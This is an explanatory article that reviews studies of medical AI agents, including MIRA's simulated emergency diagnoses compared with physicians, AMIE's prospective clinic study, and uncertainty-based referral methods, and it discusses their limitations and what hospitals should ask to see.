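MIRA, the agent that works in a simulated hospital record system, has outperformed human doctors on the same simulated patients. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) reports that MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of 574 emergency cases correctly. On 311 of those cases, it was correct 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians. The records came from real patients, but neither MIRA nor the doctors met them.

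### MIRA and the doctors it was compared with

The 574 patients came to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Each had one of eight diseases: appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, pulmonary embolism or pancreatic cancer. MIRA starts with the main symptom recorded at triage and questions a patient agent, which answers from the written history. It can choose among 246 blood values, 28 urine tests and 176 microbiology tests, as well as scans, and it receives the real results from the first 24 hours. It can also prescribe drugs and schedule operations. *Nature* published the study in June 2026, but MIRA runs on GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning, and newer models have long outperformed both.

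Accuracy depended heavily on the disease. MIRA recognised 146 of 148 cases of appendicitis, but only 77.6% of urinary tract infections and 72.4% of pneumonias. The doctors also found those two infections harder.

Ferber and colleagues chose patients in a way that made the test easier than an ordinary shift. They kept only patients whose diagnosis on leaving the emergency department matched the final one, because they wanted cases that a doctor could solve with the first day's results. This rule is sensible for a fair test, but it excludes every patient whom the emergency doctors misdiagnosed, and a hospital would most want help with those patients. In some of the pancreatic cancer cases, a biopsy had confirmed the cancer before the patient arrived, and both MIRA and the doctors could look that up.

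The four board-certified physicians worked at a German university hospital and had 7 to 11 years of experience. They used a screen designed to resemble hospital software, where they could chat with the patient agent, tick boxes to order tests, and prescribe from a medication chart. They had the same information as MIRA but no turn limit, while MIRA had to finish within about 20 turns. A second group of four residents and two specialists got 71.1% of the same 311 cases right.

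| Measure | MIRA | Board-certified physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Asked for the physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% |
| Blood values from the real record that they requested | 51.1% | 28.3% |
| Procedures from the real record that they requested | 53.5% | 38.3% |

MIRA's lead in diagnosis amounts to about 30 patients, too many to explain by chance differences between cases. It is harder to rule out that the result depended on which physicians took part, because each saw a different quarter of the patients, and one who was careless or disliked the software could have lowered the group's score considerably. German emergency departments also have no specialists in emergency medicine, so the comparison doesn't show how MIRA would do against such specialists.

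The software probably accounts for some of the difference in blood tests. Ferber and colleagues deliberately left out ready-made panels such as a full blood count, so doctors had to tick each value separately. The average patient's record contains 36 such values. An agent can easily list them all, but a person working through dozens of patients will stop ticking sooner. The doctors requested slightly more scans than MIRA, which suggests that they weren't reluctant to order tests in general.

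### Mistakes in treatment and admission

MIRA requested an operation matching the one on record for every appendicitis patient who had surgery. But across all eight diseases, it requested only about half of the recorded procedures, even though Ferber and colleagues counted only patients whom both MIRA and the doctors had diagnosed correctly. Some of the procedures it didn't request may have become necessary only later in the stay.

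MIRA's prescriptions followed guidelines more often than the doctors' did, by 35 percentage points on average. For example, MIRA was more likely to order intravenous fluids for pancreatitis. Some of the doctors may have left out routine orders because no real patient would miss treatment as a result. MIRA's choice of antibiotics sometimes departed from the guidelines.

A board-certified physician checked all 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found the wrong dose in 11, the wrong unit in eight and the wrong route (such as by mouth or into a vein) in 15. These rates are low per prescription, but they include about one wrong dose for every five patients. Ferber and colleagues don't report how much harm the errors could have done, and a slightly low dose of paracetamol matters far less than a tenfold overdose of morphine.

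The same physician found no dangerous drug interactions, allergy conflicts or unsafe opioid prescriptions. But a sample of only 56 patients could contain no such errors by chance, even if they affected up to about one patient in 20. The physician could also rate a case "likely safe" when nothing in the record suggested otherwise, so some of the favorable ratings rest on missing information.

Every patient in the main experiment had been admitted to hospital, so the experiment couldn't show whether MIRA would send the right people home. Ferber and colleagues tested that separately with 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. They determined the right answers using established criteria, including two scores doctors use to judge severity, but didn't give MIRA the scores or tell it to use them.

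| Disease | Needed admission | Admitted by MIRA | Could go home | Admitted anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 18 | 18 | 22 | 3 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 20 | 20 | 20 | 6 |

All nine mistakes were unnecessary admissions. These are safer than wrongly sending patients home, but a hospital that unnecessarily admitted three in ten of its low-risk embolism patients could soon run short of beds. The 80 cases were also variations on 20 real patients, so they provide less independent evidence than 80 separate patients would.

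### Why one agent scores 88.9% and another 37.5%

The best of four models got only 37.5% of diagnoses fully right in MedEvoEval, the simulation built from exam questions. The two tests differ in almost every respect.

| | MIRA | MedEvoEval |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Eight, mostly common | As varied as the exam questions |
| Limits | About 20 turns, with many tests allowed in one turn | Ten actions and three tests, ordered one at a time |
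| What counts as right | A judge model finds that the diagnosis agrees with the record at a set level of detail | Only the highest of five grades |
| Doctor model | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | GLM-5, with its reasoning mode switched off |

The choice of model can't be the main explanation, because GLM-5 has been tested both ways. Zhang and colleagues, the Dresden group that studied agents running on a hospital's own machines, tested it on seven of MIRA's eight diseases in a similar simulation. It scored 89.7%, 52 points higher than in MedEvoEval. The prompts, settings and language also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the high score shows that GLM-5 doesn't lack basic medical ability.

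In MedEvoEval, a serious fault in the treatment plan lowers the grade for diagnosis, so a doctor agent can name the right disease and still not count as fully right. Zhang, who built MedEvoEval, tested this rule on 2,520 saved answers and found that it changed the verdict in only 5% of them.

The strictness of the top grade probably matters more. In a separate run of 100 cases, GLM-5 got 32% of diagnoses fully right, and 80% were not dangerously wrong. MIRA's rule falls between those two standards. Nobody has marked MedEvoEval's answers by MIRA's rule, so the size of this effect is unknown.

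Nobody has varied MedEvoEval's limits either. The limit of ten actions probably hindered GLM-5 little, because the model used fewer than five on average before giving its diagnosis. The limit of three tests is more likely to have hindered it, since the model ordered 2.2 on average and must often have reached the maximum. MIRA could request dozens of blood values at once. In AgentClinic, a tighter limit halved GPT-4's accuracy.

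In Zhang's test, formatting problems made no difference to GLM-5's accuracy. It got 36% of diagnoses fully right when its malformed actions were repaired, and 39% when they weren't. Zhang didn't give GLM-5 the complete files, so it is unknown how much accuracy it loses by having to ask questions.

The range of diseases is still the most likely major cause. When only eight diseases are possible, pain in the lower right abdomen has few plausible explanations. Ferber and colleagues removed the names of diseases from the scan reports, but a description of a swollen appendix can still reveal the diagnosis. An exam question, by contrast, may depend on a rare disease or one unusual finding.

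The Dresden group came closest to testing this when they ran the same agent on the published case reports that Chiu and colleagues had collected, which cover ten groups of specialties. With Qwen-3.5 as the base model, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 72.2%, even though the scoring accepted diagnoses that were only close. Harder and more varied cases therefore seem to lower accuracy by at least 17.8 points, and stricter scoring would have widened the difference. To separate the causes, researchers would have to run one model on both sets of cases with the same limits and judge.

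### Letting a doctor decide the uncertain cases

The Dresden group tested whether disagreement between repeated runs can show which patients an agent should refer to a doctor. They ran the agent five times on each patient and measured how similar its diagnoses were in meaning. The agent kept the case if the diagnoses were similar enough; otherwise, a doctor would decide.

On the seven MIRA diseases, the agent using GLM-4.5-Air kept 272 of 551 patients and misdiagnosed three of them, an accuracy of 98.9%. Doctors would still see the other 279, about half of all patients, although the agent had diagnosed 230 of them correctly and 49 incorrectly.

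This is good evidence for using disagreement as a warning sign, and disagreement worked better than the model's own probabilities. The group showed why by removing the patient agent's history, so that the agent could give unreliable answers. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2% and the five diagnoses disagreed much more often, but the probabilities fell much less. For pneumonia, they rose above 0.90 while accuracy fell.

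The method was less effective on the published case reports. At the best threshold the group tried, the agent kept the 32% of patients it was supposed to be sure about and was right about 89.9% of them. Some of the misdiagnoses came up every time. In one patient with high blood calcium, for example, the agent diagnosed a bone marrow cancer when the cause was an overactive parathyroid gland.

A hospital also can't copy the threshold from the study. Replacing the program that compares the diagnoses raised the share of patients kept at one threshold from 63% to 74%, without making the agent more accurate for those patients. Running every consultation five times takes about five times as much computing.

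### Real people as patients

MIRA's patient agent is given the patient's history and answers consistently when a doctor rephrases a question. The history comes from a discharge summary, so the doctor who wrote it has already separated the relevant facts from the rest. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and leave out details that seem unimportant to them.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to act on, with help from either a language model or whatever source they would normally use. The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual sources. Participants often gave the model too little information, and some ignored a correct suggestion.

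The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated users, whose results didn't predict how real people would do. The participants weren't ill, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now outdated. But the failure came mostly from the conversation, and a more knowledgeable model won't necessarily fix that. A system that leads the consultation, as a doctor does, might do better than one that waits for the user to ask the right question.

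### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE leads the consultation and, unlike MIRA, has talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

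A physician watched every chat by video call and could stop it for any of four reasons, such as a risk of harm or serious distress. No supervisor had to stop a chat, but supervisors commented three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's mistake of treating a past operation as upcoming.

Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the journal publication in October. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats. None of the hundred chats was stopped, which is encouraging, but a serious problem could still occur in up to about 3% of chats.

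Eight weeks later, three doctors read each patient's chart to establish the final diagnosis. The table covers the 98 patients who also kept their appointment.

| Where AMIE listed the final diagnosis | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% |
| Among the first three | 73 | 75% |
| Among the first seven | 88 | 90% |

The 90% is not directly comparable with MIRA's 88.9%, because AMIE could list up to seven diseases and MIRA had to give only one. AMIE also had no examination findings or test results, so ranking the right diagnosis first in 56% of cases is a respectable result.

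AMIE may have influenced the diagnoses that researchers used to judge its accuracy. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, and their charts often contained only the opinion of the doctor who had seen them, who had been sent AMIE's list. The three chart reviewers didn't see AMIE's output, but that couldn't undo any effect on the doctor's opinion. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for the patients without a confirming test than for the others, which is consistent with such an effect, although their illnesses may also have been simpler.

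The same problem affects the comparison with the clinic's doctors. Physicians who didn't know whether a plan came from AMIE or a doctor found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. However, the doctors could examine their patients and read AMIE's findings, so the study compares AMIE alone with doctors who had AMIE's help.

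### What the clinic revealed about everyday use

Some of the practical problems would never have come up in a simulation, where a patient always has the complaint listed in its file. Two patients had to leave the study during the chat because they wanted to talk about something other than the complaint they had booked for. One raised a mental health problem and the other a matter related to pregnancy, both topics the study excluded.

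System failures prevented another five patients from finishing. After 50 consultations, the replies had become so slow that the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but the results combine two versions of AMIE.

Doctors didn't always use the information either. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the conversation or summary before the visit. A hospital could buy an excellent history-taking agent and gain nothing from it if doctors have no time between appointments to read what it collects.

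The participants were also not typical of the clinic's patients. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, but only 140 eligible patients agreed to take part. Participants had to speak English as their main language, have a single complaint and use a computer rather than a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but the participants tended to be younger. People with several illnesses, poor eyesight or little experience with computers could have had much more trouble.

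The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE led to better diagnoses or faster recovery. It also can't show whether AMIE saved doctors time, because a physician had to watch every chat. Google has also tested AMIE in video consultations, but only in simulated settings and not yet with real patients (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*).

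Agent Hospital's successor, Tsinghua University's Zijing AI Hospital, is also meant for clinical practice. It has 54 agents in 27 departments, with trials in nine hospitals. Its agents learn from simulated patients, as Agent Hospital's did. The numbers of agents and hospitals show the project's size, but not how often the agents are right about real patients or how often doctors catch their mistakes. Both rates matter if a doctor makes the final decision, because a doctor who approves whatever the agent suggests doesn't protect patients from its mistakes.

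### What a hospital should ask to see

Cases from outside the developer's data should come first. Much of the evidence on doctor agents comes from one Boston medical centre. It supplied the records for MIRA, DxEvolve and Hager and colleagues' study, and AMIE's clinic also belongs to it. These records may also have been in the models' training data, which Ferber and colleagues consider unlikely but can't exclude.

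A hospital can avoid both problems by running the agent on its own recent patients without showing anyone the answers. This trial should include two groups that were absent from MIRA's main test, the patients whom the hospital's emergency doctors first misdiagnosed and those who turned out to have nothing serious.

The results should separate mistakes by how much harm they could do, since two agents can be equally accurate without being equally safe. Suppose each misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients. One confuses mild infections that need the same treatment, while the other sends 20 people with a pulmonary embolism home.

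Someone also has to check the apparent errors, because a diagnosis that disagrees with the record isn't always wrong. The Dresden group's agent lost credit for diagnosing an inflamed pouch of fat on the bowel, as the scan report described. The hospital had recorded diverticulitis because its coding system had no code for the other condition. Physicians reviewed 181 of the agent's cases and found that in 4.4% of them its diagnosis was valid but disagreed with the record.

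Averages can also hide poor results for one group of patients. The Dresden group's agent was less accurate with older patients than with younger adults in both sets of Boston cases. The researchers can't tell whether the cause is bias, incomplete records or the greater complexity of older people's illnesses. Whatever the cause, the risk falls on patients who are already more likely to come to harm.

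Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA's stability by changing the patient's sex, language or attitude in 80 cases. Changing the sex lowered accuracy by ten points. They describe MIRA as stable because this drop wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Before correction, the plausible range for the drop was 2.5 to 17.5 points. A larger test is needed, and a hospital shouldn't accept this result as proof that sex makes no difference.

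Finally, the hospital should ask for a prospective trial that compares doctors who have the agent with doctors who don't. The trial should follow patients long enough to find missed diagnoses. It should also count unnecessary tests and admissions and measure the time doctors spend checking the agent's work. AMIE's prospective study had no comparison group, and MIRA's study made a comparison but didn't involve living patients.

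Such a trial has to be large. If doctors misdiagnose 10% of patients and the agent would reduce this to 8%, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if they assigned whole clinics to one group or the other, because patients at the same clinic tend to be similar. The developer should keep the model unchanged during the trial, and the hospital should repeat at least the silent test whenever it receives a new version.
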